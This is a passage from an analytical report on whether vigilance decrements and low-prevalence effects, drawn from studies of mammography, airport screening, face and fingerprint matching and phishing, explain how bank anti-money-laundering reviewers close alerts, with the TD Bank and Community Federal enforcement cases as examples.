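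Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested airport screeners on simulated baggage X-rays for an hour, with or without breaks. Performance did not fall over the hour in either group, although screeners who took breaks reported less distress. Target prevalence did shift the screeners' criterion, meaning how readily they reported a target.

### When people set their own pace

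Unlike a skip on Mackworth's clock, an alert file stays open, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can go back and reread it. The lapse then only delays the review, unless the reviewer closes the alert without going back. The reviewer also decides when to move on to the next alert, subject to any targets the bank sets.

The clock also moved much faster, making 3,600 movements an hour, while an alert reviewer probably handles a few files in that time, or at most a few dozen. The Dalhousie review notes an old suggestion that criterion shifts dominate when events are slow, and that losses of *d*′ become more pronounced as events speed up. If that is right, any vigilance decrement among alert reviewers should mostly be a shift to a stricter criterion. But people who inspect lasting images at their own pace are the better guide to alert review.

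#### Mammograms in England

Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms in the English breast-screening programme. They normally go through a batch in the same order, so if attention fades, both will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. The CO-OPS trial tested a remedy in which one reader went through the batch forwards and the other backwards. The protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening*, predicted that this would increase the number of cancers found.

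The trial randomly assigned batches to be read in the same order or opposite orders. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that it included 1,194,147 women at 46 centres between December 2012 and November 2014. Taylor-Phillips and others reported in 2016 that reversing the order had no effect.

That result is evidence against a large drop in vigilance within a batch, but it provides little evidence about longer sessions. A typical batch contained 35 women and took about 40 minutes, at an average of 69 seconds per case. Many readers then went straight on to another batch, so the first case in a batch could be a reader's hundredth since a break.

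Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore reanalysed the data, counting cases from each reader's last real break, which they defined as 20 minutes without entering a decision. The data covered 360 readers and 1,069,566 women, about 1% of whom had a cancer found at screening or within the next three years. The table shows their model's estimates. "Recalled" means the reader wanted the woman to come back for more tests.

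| Cases since last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but their cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Recalls and reading times rose again after a break, and rose more after a night away than after a short pause. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that these readers had no vigilance decrement and should be free to choose their own breaks.

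However, their estimate does not rule out a small decline. The odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists found a significant 5% fall over the first 100 cases, along with 19% fewer false alarms. The two estimates of the decline are similar, although only the Norwegian one is statistically significant.

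The English data are better protected against false trends. A reader who puts difficult cases aside could create one, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues excluded cases read out of order. They found the same falls in recalls and reading time whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women at the start and the end cannot explain the falls. Differences between fast and slow readers cannot explain them either, because the pattern appeared in sessions of every length.

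They explain it with the two thresholds that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed for low prevalence. As the session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before recalling a woman. Time on task and low prevalence would then both lead to quicker decisions and fewer "yes" answers. But half of the speeding up happened in the first 20 cases, and some of that could be readers settling into the task rather than losing attention.

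The harm from a stricter criterion depends on how strict the person was to begin with. Suppose a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 has 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are true, and their criterion rises by 0.3 during a session. If it starts at −0.5, which is lenient, they make about 2 more misses and 93 fewer needless escalations. If it starts at 1, they make about 5 more misses and only 12 fewer needless escalations. The English readers may have started out lenient enough to become stricter without many more misses. A reviewer who already closes nearly everything is less able to do so.

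#### Baggage at European airports

European rules require airport screeners to stop looking at X-rays after 20 minutes. The limit apparently comes from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested a longer limit at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20 or so, and analysed 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second. The screeners inspected 436,512 images of cabin bags. Software inserted pictures of prohibited items into some of the images, as many airports do routinely, so the researchers could count how many each screener found.

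The long-session group found 85.5% of the inserted items and the control group 85.7%. This is only a limited test of hour-long sessions, because screeners could stop when they felt tired, and sessions in the long group averaged just under 35 minutes.

Within that group, detection held steady over time when the workload was low or average, but fell when screeners handled many images a minute. Their decisions became slightly faster at every workload, and they sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

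Neither of the classic theories explains this well. If boredom were to blame, detection should fall most when there are few bags to inspect. If screeners were running out of mental resources, it is hard to see why they would speed up. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's theory that people search less thoroughly over time to save effort, though not necessarily on purpose. This theory fits the results, but the researchers could not measure false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners needed more evidence before flagging a bag or became less able to recognise threats.

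A larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), found that detection fell over the session even when sessions lasted no more than 25 minutes. It analysed 642,035 inserted images seen by 1,482 screeners over two years. The fall was small, at roughly 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time on task, but it was steeper when the workload was high. Screeners also became quicker on the images where they missed the item, but hardly any quicker on those where they found it, which is what one would expect if they increasingly gave up early.

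In both airport studies, the differences between screeners were much larger than the effect of time. These studies and the mammography results suggest that people who control their own pace lose little vigilance over a session unless they are working fast.

### What each effect would look like in a bank's logs

A bank's case-management system can record who reviewed an alert, when they opened it and what they decided. If the bank also adds test alerts with known answers, it can calculate what share of true alerts each reviewer misses. The table gives invented miss rates for two queues, one in which 4% of alerts are true and one in which 40% are. "Fresh" means in the first half hour of a session or after a proper break.

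| | 4% queue, fresh | 4% queue, after two hours | 40% queue, fresh | 40% queue, after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-prevalence effect only | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Vigilance decrement only | 15% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 30% | 45% | 15% | 25% |

A vigilance decrement makes misses rise and reviews get shorter as the session goes on, and both recover after a break. It should appear in either queue, most clearly when reviewers are rushing. In a low-prevalence effect, misses rise as the queue's yield falls, whatever the hour, even on the first alert of the morning. In the last row, the decline is steeper in the 4% queue, as Baddeley and Colquhoun's results suggest it might be.

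Low alert prevalence and fading attention both produce low escalation rates and short reviews, so a bank cannot use those measures to tell the two apart. It has to compare the same reviewers at different points in a session and in queues with different yields. Even then, several other factors can produce a similar pattern.

Reviewers may choose the order of their work. If they take the easy alerts first, the later ones are harder, and they will miss more of them even if their attention hasn't faded. Their reviews would probably also get longer, which could hide a real tendency to rush. If they start with the hard alerts while they are fresh, the bank could see reviews get shorter over the day and wrongly blame fatigue. The software should assign the order at random, or at least record when a reviewer skips an alert.

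Breaks are also harder to identify in alert review than in breast screening. A mammogram reader very rarely takes 20 minutes over one case, so a 20-minute gap between decisions almost certainly means a break. An alert reviewer could easily spend that long on a complicated customer. A bank using the same rule would count some of the most careful reviews as breaks, so it would also need to look at activity within the file.

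The effect of time of day can also be mistaken for the effect of time worked. A reviewer with a daily quota may hurry at four o'clock to meet it, even after a long lunch. Comparing reviewers who started work at different times would help separate the two. And if only the fastest reviewers reach their fortieth alert of the day, the average review time will fall for later alerts even if nobody speeds up. Tracking each reviewer separately avoids that mistake.

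Comparisons between queues have a different weakness, because the queues differ in more than prevalence. True alerts in the 40% queue may come from a rule that catches blatant cases, so reviewers would miss fewer of them at any prevalence. Comparing one queue before and after the bank raises a rule's threshold doesn't fully solve this, because the change removes the weakest alerts and may leave true ones that are easier to recognise. Evans and colleagues avoided the problem by showing radiologists the same 100 mammograms at both levels of prevalence. A bank could similarly place equivalent test alerts in both queues, at random points in the session.

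## Should an effect found in image search appear in alert review?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people looking for an object or a lesion in a picture. Alert review is very different from a job like baggage screening. Reviewers also search, for example for matching deposits in a relative's account, but they then have to decide what the records mean.

| | Baggage screening | Alert review |
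|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Seconds | Minutes, with an average probably well under an hour |
| Target | An object visible in an image | A pattern inferred from several records |
| Right answer | Usually clear once someone opens the bag | Often open to dispute, sometimes never known |
| Feedback | Quick for bags that staff search and for test images, rare for real items missed | Slow for escalated alerts, rare for closed ones |
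| Written reasons | None for a cleared bag | Often a short note, depending on the bank's policy |
| Cost of a miss | A weapon may reach an aircraft | Laundering goes unreported, and the bank may face a penalty |
| Cost of a needless flag | A hand search | Investigators' time, and perhaps awkward questions for an innocent customer |

The extra time should remove one source of misses, because an alert reviewer is unlikely to close a file by reflex, the way volunteers press "no" in a fast computer task. But the reviewer also has more opportunities to stop early, because they have to separately open each record that might matter.

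Alert reviewers look for a pattern rather than an object, but this difference probably matters less because the low-prevalence effect doesn't require a search. Lyu and colleagues point out that it also occurs when people judge items one at a time, both in older vigilance research and in their own pilot experiments.

The effect could be worse when reviewers are unsure of the right answer. If their criterion rises from 0 to 0.7, the share of true alerts missed rises from 7% to 21% when true and harmless alerts are easy to tell apart (*d*′ = 3), and from 23% to 48% when they are hard to tell apart (*d*′ = 1.5). The formula for the best criterion also divides by *d*′, so a reviewer with weak evidence has good reason to rely more on how common true alerts are.

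These arguments make it plausible that the effect carries over to alert review, but they don't show that it does. Experiments on faces, fingerprints and emails come somewhat closer to testing this.

### Faces and identity documents

Someone checking a face against an identity document can see both images and must decide whether the differences between them are innocent. The rightful owner may have aged since the photo was taken, and an impostor may closely resemble the owner. Similarly, an alert reviewer must judge whether a restaurant's extra cash came from a good season or from crime. In face-matching experiments, the rare target is usually an impostor, and a miss means accepting the impostor's document.

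Papesh and Goldinger found in 2014 that people missed 45% of false IDs when false IDs were rare, as Papesh recounts in Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* Only 10% of the pairs people compared were mismatched. When half were mismatched, people missed about 25%, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Giving people a second look at some of the pairs did not solve the problem, so hasty key-pressing is an unlikely explanation.

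Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell had earlier found no such effect. In their experiments, people who had seen 49 genuine pairs were no worse at spotting a final impostor than people whose first 49 pairs included 24 impostors. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) object that the final impostor looked much more like the document's owner than the earlier ones did. People used to obvious impostors may have been unprepared for a subtle one, which could have hidden an effect of prevalence.

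The two teams also differed on feedback, which may explain much of the conflict. Bindemann's participants were not told after each pair whether they were right. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found that people responded to prevalence only when they received feedback after every pair. Prevalence then changed their criterion but not their ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. People who rarely saw impostors had adopted a strict criterion by the second block of 50 pairs.

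In one experiment by Weatherford and colleagues, 83 students each judged 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatched. Some students were told the result of every decision, some were told only about their errors, and the rest got no feedback. Prevalence shifted the criterion in both groups that got feedback, but had no detectable effect in the group that got none. With only about nine students in each combination of prevalence and feedback, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

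A further experiment, with 85 students, made the task harder by replacing one of the two photos with a selfie taken at least a year earlier. Prevalence then shifted the criterion even without feedback, though less strongly, so the effect may be more robust when innocent differences are large. That would be a problem for banks, because honest customers' accounts vary a great deal.

Experience does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) compared members of the public with people who check IDs at work. In the second experiment, 704 participants, including bouncers, bartenders, police officers and border guards, compared passport photos with short videos of faces. All the groups showed the effect, and its size again depended on feedback. The professionals took part through an online panel,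 where accepting a fake passport had no consequences, so the results are better evidence of their skill than of their care on the job.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprint comparison is slower and more analytical. The examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clear one from a suspect and decides whether they come from the same person.

Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, gave 287 people 100 fingerprint pairs each, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched. Half the participants received feedback after every pair. People missed a larger share of matches when matches were rare, and mistook a larger share of non-matches for matches when non-matches were rare. Both effects appeared only with feedback and came largely from a change in people's criterion for calling a match.

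These participants had no training, so Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 116 forensic science trainees and 108 novices in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*. All received feedback. Participants mistook 45% of non-matching pairs for matches when half of the pairs were non-matching, and 70% when only 10% were. Trainees were slightly better than novices at distinguishing matches from non-matches, but prevalence affected both groups equally.

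The 70% comes from a very hard task. In the condition with 90% matches, participants judged about 81% of the pairs correctly, but would have scored 90% by calling every pair a match. As in alert review, the most accurate policy would have been useless, because it would have cleared nobody.

Before each decision in this experiment, half of the participants rated how similar the two prints were in each of five regions. The others rated features of the image, such as its brightness. Rating the regions did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Writing a closing note is somewhat like making those ratings, since it also requires the reviewer to look at particular evidence. But the reviewer can choose which evidence to mention, and may write the note after deciding. On this evidence, banks should not assume that requiring a written reason will protect against misses.

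### Malicious email

Spotting malicious emails is in some ways the task most similar to alert review, because people have to judge text and context, and most messages are harmless.

Results from experiments on email attacks conflict. In one experiment, people did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails, of which attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20%. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Other researchers tried to reproduce the finding with real emails, a larger set of messages and an additional rate of 3%, but found no significant differences between the groups in misses, criterion or *d*′.

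At a rate of 1%, only three of 300 emails are attacks, so each person's miss rate is a very rough estimate. Neither experiment tested a 50% rate, and smaller differences in prevalence usually produce smaller effects. But the range from 1% to 20% probably covers many alert queues. If the effect is hard to detect within that range, a bank could struggle to detect it by comparing two of its own queues, even if reviewers in both miss a larger share of suspicious activity than they would at 50%.

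### When rare targets make people flag more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, as in the prevalence-induced concept change described earlier. In a study by Levari and colleagues, people saw dots one at a time, ranging from clearly blue to clearly purple, and said whether each was blue, without receiving feedback. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range, and this share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call ambiguous dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

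The same team found the effect in a task closer to alert review. People acting as an ethics board decided whether to allow proposed scientific studies, which ranged from harmless to clearly unethical. When unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Whether a set of cash deposits is suspicious is also a matter of judgment, so a reviewer who seldom sees flagrant laundering might start to find ordinary irregularities suspicious.

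In Lyu and colleagues' version of the dot experiment, whether people narrowed or widened the category depended on feedback and on the order of the sessions. People who did the session with feedback first tended to stay strict in the session without it. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who had the feedback session first did not widen the category once the feedback stopped.

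This order effect could matter to banks because reviewers may get regular feedback as trainees and very little afterwards. The expectations they carry over would depend on the cases they trained on. They could expect crime to be common after a course full of true alerts, or rare after supervised practice on the live queue.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* supports the first possibility. In its experiment, 48 students acted as firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from among harmless ones in a virtual building. Students who were correctly told that hazards would be rarer after training still removed more harmless cylinders than students for whom hazards stayed about as common. If reviewers behave like this, someone who has just left a course full of laundering cases may escalate too many alerts at first, even after a supervisor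 explains that most real alerts are harmless.

The widening effect also has limits. Levari's participants saw targets become rarer as they worked, but reviewers see no such decline in a queue where 4% of alerts have been true for years. Removing feedback doesn't always produce widening either. In Growns and Kukucka's fingerprint task, it eliminated the effect of prevalence. In two letter-search experiments, people without feedback gave more false alarms when targets were rare, but their miss rate did not reliably change.

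### What feedback do alert reviewers get?

Banks hear little from the authorities about the SARs they file, and normally nothing about the alerts that reviewers close. A bank might discover a missed case if police later ask about the customer, if another alert leads to an investigation, or if a colleague rechecks the file. The first two could take months or years, and the reviewer who closed the alert may never find out.

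Reviewers can learn more from inside the bank, but there seem to be no public figures on how much banks tell them. In the 2018 survey of large US banks, 42% of cases led to a SAR. This suggests that a bank that told reviewers what happened to their escalations would, more often than not, be telling them that no SAR was filed. An investigator can decide not to file a SAR on an alert that was well worth escalating, but the reviewer could easily conclude that escalating it was a mistake.

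Weatherford and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in ID checks. A screener who rejects a genuine document soon learns of the mistake, because the owner protests and produces another one, but a screener who accepts a fake will probably never see the impostor again.

In a bank, the invented reviewer from the first section could hear about far more needless escalations than misses. Out of 1,000 alerts, the reviewer escalates 60 needlessly and misses 8. Suppose investigators return every needless escalation, and a quality checker rechecks a random 5% of closed alerts and spots every miss among them. The checker would look at about 45 of the 908 closed alerts and find 0.4 misses on average. At ten alerts a day, the reviewer would hear about a needless escalation three times a week and a miss roughly once a year.

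In practice the checker would probably find even fewer misses, because a short closing note seldom shows which records the reviewer opened. A checker who reads only the note would approve many of the misses, and the reviewer would get positive feedback for them.

One-sided feedback of this kind should make reviewers less willing to escalate, because almost every mistake they see is a needless escalation. Some evidence for this comes from the opposite case. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment by Kunar and others in which feedback exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed. Participants became willing enough to report cancer that the usual low-prevalence effect reversed, even though cancers were still rare. The feedback came in summaries after blocks of trials, so people can respond to summaries as well as to feedback after each case.

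Delayed feedback could weaken the effect. Caruso and colleagues cite research in which delayed feedback disrupted unconscious learning but left deliberate learning intact, and they suggest that the low-prevalence effect may come from unconscious learning. If so, an escalation that comes back after three weeks would change a reviewer's habits less than a message that appears at once. A monthly report of a reviewer's share of "unproductive" escalations could still change their behaviour, because the reviewer can deliberately try to lower that share. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had yet to test delayed or incomplete feedback in experiments like theirs.

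### Which way should reviewers lean?

The prediction for a bank depends on why feedback matters. In Lyu and colleagues' explanation, people become stricter because feedback shows them their false alarms. Papesh and colleagues suggested that people learn from feedback how rare the targets are. Both explanations fit the face-matching results, but they lead to different predictions for reviewers who never learn what happened to their alerts. These reviewers should not become stricter if that requires seeing their own errors. But if knowing that targets are rare is enough, they may become stricter without feedback, since many will already have heard that more than nine in ten alerts are false positives.

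Fleck and Mitroff's result favours the second explanation, at least in part, because their volunteers got no feedback but knew in advance how rare the tools would be. The paper on the rescue experiment also reviews research in which people missed more targets merely because they had been told that targets were extremely rare, but it adds that instructions usually have less influence than experience.

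The table shows what these theories predict for different kinds of feedback.

| What reviewers learn | Predicted change when true alerts are rare |
|---|---|
| Neither outcomes nor how rare true alerts are | Little change, or more lenient if true alerts have recently become rarer |
| How rare true alerts are, but no outcomes | Stricter, though perhaps only slightly |
| Both kinds of error, soon after each decision | Stricter, as in most laboratory studies |
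| Many needless escalations, but hardly any misses | Stricter, possibly more than with balanced feedback |
| Mostly misses, for example after an inspection | More lenient |

Many reviewers probably belong in the second or fourth row. They know that most alerts are harmless, and any feedback they get on their own decisions is likely to be about escalations. The ordinary low-prevalence effect is therefore more likely than its opposite, although it should be weaker than in many laboratory studies because reviewers lack feedback on closures. Reviewers at a bank that has just been fined for missed alerts may be closer to the last row, at least for a while.

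All of this is inferred from other tasks. No published experiment appears to have varied prevalence among alert reviewers, with or without feedback. Reviewers also face quotas, backlogs and the fear of personal blame, which laboratory volunteers do not, and these pressures could easily outweigh any effect of low prevalence.

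## Do reviewers in banks close alerts by default?

Reviewers close more than nine in ten alerts, but a perfect reviewer with the same queue would too, so the closure rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Closing by default means deciding that an alert is harmless before the records justify it, either by demanding too much evidence to escalate it or by looking at too little. No published study appears to have measured how many true alerts reviewers miss in a live queue. The evidence from banks consists of regulators' findings against individual banks and a few studies of how practitioners judge cases.

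### Practitioners judging written cases

Bank employees did no better than chance in the most relevant experiment. In *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023) gave 12 short written cases, based on real ones, to 80 bank employees responsible for anti-money-laundering work, who had 6.7 years' experience on average, and to 75 postgraduate business students with none. Half of the real cases had ended in a conviction for money laundering. Participants judged whether each case showed suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

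The employees got 50.1% right and the students 51.2%. The employees' average confidence was 69%, and even when they said they were certain, they were right only about 65% of the time. Ogbeide and colleagues also scored the answers by the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The employees scored 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on every answer.

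The table shows which way people leaned. The figures follow from the share of correct answers on each case.

| | Bank employees | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Called suspicious when there was a conviction | 66% | 69% |
| Called suspicious when there was none | 66% | 67% |
| *d*′ | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| *c* | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Both groups leaned towards suspicion, which is the opposite of closing by default. Ogbeide and colleagues call this a preference for false-positive over false-negative errors, which in alert review would mean preferring needless escalations to missed cases. In one case, a 25-year-old student deposited about $2,200 in small notes three times a month for two months, and became rude when a teller asked about her occupation. Nobody was convicted, but 79% of the employees called the case suspicious.

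Fear of a fine can't be the main reason employees leaned toward calling cases suspicious, since the students had no bank to protect and leaned just as far. The official risk indicators don't explain it either. Eight of the 12 cases carried high-risk markers for the customer, the product and the country, but the employees called those eight suspicious slightly less often than the other four (63% compared with 72%). Anyone relying on the markers would have been misled, since five of the eight cases had ended without a conviction.

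At the large US banks in the 2018 survey, only about one alert in ten seems to have survived the first review, while these employees called two-thirds of the written cases suspicious. Low prevalence is one possible reason that reviewers escalate so much less in live queues, but there are more mundane ones. The researchers organised their cases by laundering technique, so even the innocent ones resembled a known scheme, whereas many real alerts have an obvious explanation. Calling a written case suspicious also created no extra work, unlike escalating a real alert.

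The 50% accuracy is weaker evidence of poor reviewing than it appears. A verdict, like a SAR, is a poor guide to whether an alert deserved escalation. There were only six cases of each kind, and a different twelve might have given a quite different result. Participants also had no further records to open, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers stop looking too soon.

The experiment was part of a doctoral thesis, *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, 2023), for which Ogbeide also polled 1,497 people involved in such assessments and interviewed nine experts. Practitioners most often gauged the accuracy of their judgements by their organisation's policies and procedures. *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, which also draws on a poll of 1,497 people and nine interviews, found that fear of repercussions for independent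 judgement influenced assessments.

If that is right, reviewers' leanings may depend more on what their bank's procedures reward than on what they have learned from the alerts they review. But self-reports are weak evidence of how people decide, and few reviewers would tell a pollster that they close alerts out of habit.

### Closed alerts at TD Bank

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, gives the clearest official account of bank staff closing alerts by rule of thumb. It describes a group of New York companies that claimed to deal in precious metals and began depositing large amounts of cash soon after opening accounts in February 2021. They soon sent more than 99% of it on to other banks, some of it abroad. When their transactions raised alerts, TD Bank staff closed the alerts if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels".

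The staff assumed that payments between two firms in the same trade were innocent, so they closed alerts even when there were other warning signs, such as excessive cash or bad press about the other party. The bank filed no SAR on the group until April 2022, after it had received several subpoenas. By then more than a year had passed, and the suspicious transactions eventually came to about $200 million.

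This is close to what closing by default would look like, because staff let one reassuring fact settle the matter. In terms of Wolfe and Van Wert's account of visual search, they may have stopped looking when they saw the name, or they may have seen the cash and decided that it wasn't enough. FinCEN doesn't count the alerts closed this way, so we can't tell from its account how common the practice was or how often those closures were wrong.

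The failure also lay partly in the monitoring system. TD Bank had "paused" a rule for large cash deposits by businesses in 2011 and left it off for at least a decade. With the rule on, the system would have raised more than 150 further alerts on the same companies. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

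### Alerts closed by software

In a more recent case, software wrongly closed alerts without a reviewer taking part. In May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises federally chartered banks, announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The bank's alert-sorting software had automatically closed "a very high percentage" of alerts, including some that should have gone forward for further review. The OCC blamed flaws in the system's logic, data and methodology.

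In the order, the OCC also criticised the bank's staffing, internal controls and independent testing, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It must hire a consultant to review past transactions, and the consultant can recommend new SARs on activity in alerts that the software closed, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

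Software of this kind doesn't get bored or discouraged by a long run of harmless alerts, so the case shows that a bank can close nearly all its alerts, some of them wrongly, without any low-prevalence effect in a human reviewer. But people chose the software's settings, and a bank that believes almost all its alerts are false may be slow to question software that closes almost all of them.

### What a failure rate would mean

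The OCC's findings, like FinCEN's, describe bad closures without reporting them as a share of a known sample. A percentage would be more useful, but it would depend heavily on which closures the examiner picked.

The hypothetical reviewer from the first section misses 20% of true alerts and escalates 6.25% of harmless ones. In a queue of 1,000 alerts, of which 4% are true, the reviewer closes 908 and is wrong about 8 of them, a failure rate of 0.9%. If an examiner sampled 1,000 alerts only on high-risk customers, of which 30% were true, the same reviewer would have missed 60 and correctly closed 656, a failure rate of 8.4%. That rate is more than nine times as high because more of the alerts are true, even though the reviewer is equally accurate in both cases.

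Regulators have good reason to concentrate on high-risk customers, since a random sample would contain mostly harmless alerts. But a high failure rate in a sample of high-risk customers doesn't show that reviewers are careless with the rest of the queue. A low failure rate in a random sample doesn't show that they are careful either, since closing the whole ordinary queue unread would give a rate of only 4%.

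### Filing reports to be safe

Banks also have a reason to file SARs instead of closing alerts. A bank that fails to report a criminal may face a heavy fine, while a needless SAR takes some staff time. The customer won't complain, because the bank must keep the report secret. The description of "defensive postures" quoted earlier came from Redhead's interviews. Ogbeide and colleagues likewise warn that the threat of enforcement may skew decisions, and that compliance officers under unfair pressure will protect themselves instead of preventing laundering.

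The evidence for defensive filing is mostly testimony and reasoning about incentives. To measure it, someone would have to judge which SARs rest on too little suspicion, and there is no independent right answer to check those judgments against. In the 2018 survey, banks filed SARs on an average of 42% of the cases that survived the first review. They would be unlikely to drop more than half of these cases if they filed whenever they were in doubt, so the survey does put some limit on how common defensive filing could be.

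A fine doesn't guarantee that a bank will keep leaning towards reporting, either. FinCEN had already penalised TD Bank in 2013 for failing to file SARs connected with a Ponzi scheme, which it blamed partly on poor training. Three years later, the bank had a growing backlog of alerts and too few people to review them.

#### How a bank can close too much and report too much

A bank can both file defensively and close alerts carelessly, because the two happen at different stages. The first reviewer works through a queue in which true alerts are rare, while the people who decide whether to file see only the alerts that reviewer escalates. In the invented example, 4% of alerts are true at the first review. The reviewer escalates 92 alerts, of which 32 are true, so prevalence at the filing decision is 35%.

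That difference is enough to make the two decisions lean in opposite directions. The table shows the best criterion for each decision, calculated with the earlier formula and a *d*′ of 2.4. The calculation assumes that investigators gather enough new evidence to judge the case afresh.

| | First review, 4% true | Filing decision, 35% true |
|---|---|---|
| Best *c* if both errors cost the same | 1.32 | 0.26 |
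| Best *c* if a miss costs ten times as much | 0.36 | −0.70 |
| True alerts dropped, at ten to one | 20% | 3% |
| Harmless alerts passed on or reported, at ten to one | 6% | 31% |

In the last two rows, the reviewer and the investigator both treat a miss as ten times as bad as a needless escalation or report. The reviewer still closes a fifth of the true alerts, and the investigator still files reports on nearly a third of the innocent customers whose alerts the reviewer escalates. More than a third of the bank's SARs concern harmless activity, so a researcher who studied only the SARs might call the bank defensive, while one who looked for closed alerts on known criminals might call it negligent.

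Reviewers and investigators probably don't weigh the errors equally, which should widen the gap. Reviewers probably hear more about needless escalations than about misses, whereas an investigator who decides against filing may have to defend that decision to an examiner. Closing an alert may therefore be safer for the reviewer, especially one with a daily quota, even though filing is safer for the investigator.

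### Other explanations for bad closures

Low prevalence is only one possible reason why reviewers close true alerts, and TD Bank's record offers evidence for several others.

Overwork is the most obvious explanation. By 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 alerts waiting, and it reviewed fewer than 60% within its own time limits. An internal plan that year blamed low staffing and problems with the monitoring system. In 2019, after a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", the global head of anti-money-laundering suggested looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor" and to cut the time analysts spent. The bank also brought in contractors, whose work employees described as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent".

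A backlog mainly explains why reports are late. FinCEN counted more than 6,000 late SARs from the backlog years, worth over $500 million, but a reviewer hasn't missed anything in an alert that nobody has opened. Pressure to clear the queue could well have led reviewers to close alerts hastily too, and a suggestion to reduce rigour is some evidence that it did.

However, the bank reported that it had the alert backlog under control in 2020, before the precious-metals companies opened their accounts. If the backlog had been the whole problem, reviewers should have been more careful by the time those accounts opened. Some pressure probably remained, because in 2022 the bank had more alerts and fewer anti-money-laundering staff than in 2020.

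Poor training fits the "jewels" closures better. The bank's own procedures listed precious-metals dealers among its highest-risk customers, so a jeweller's name should have made staff more careful. According to FinCEN, analysts who handled referrals from branch employees also often failed to recognise laundering methods, and some managers had never worked in the field. A reviewer who doesn't know what laundering through a metals dealer looks like will have a low *d*′ and will miss true alerts at any prevalence.

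But the same habit could come from experience. A reviewer who has checked hundreds of payments between jewellers and found nothing wrong will learn that such names usually mean a harmless alert. That shortcut might predict the outcome of the next alert well for years. FinCEN attributes the closures to an assumption but doesn't explain whether reviewers picked it up from colleagues, a manager or the alerts themselves. The closed files would look the same whether the cause was a training failure or a low-prevalence effect.

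A bad closure can also look worse than it was if the reviewer lacked information. TD Bank obtained the companies' financial statements and tax returns, which contained many inconsistencies, only when the companies applied for a loan. Anyone who reviewed an alert before then had to judge the cash without these documents. The bank also found in 2019 that it had never given a risk score to 1.6 million customers.

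There is a little experimental evidence that customer checks matter. Mat-Isa, Mohd-Sanusi and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering risk judgement and decision-making*, gave case-based questionnaires to 122 employees of three large Malaysian banks and found that the employees' judgements were related to the extent of the checks. Gaps in the file would lower *d*′, which would give reviewers a reason to raise their criterion.

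Finally, reviewers may close alerts because they have been told to. If practitioners rely on procedures as much as Ogbeide's poll suggests, a written rule that a certain pattern is harmless could produce thousands of identical closures, even if no reviewer is personally inclined to close alerts. Community Federal took this to an extreme by building its closing rules into software.

At TD Bank, the documented instructions went to branch staff, who had repeatedly reported a man later convicted of running a laundering network that moved more than $400 million through the bank. A manager told them to stop sending reports on certain people in the network for six months because an investigation was already open. Some staff who received such instructions concluded that the activity must be acceptable. When alert reviewers don't respond to reports, others can learn to expect nothing wrong.

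### Why enforcement cases can't settle the matter

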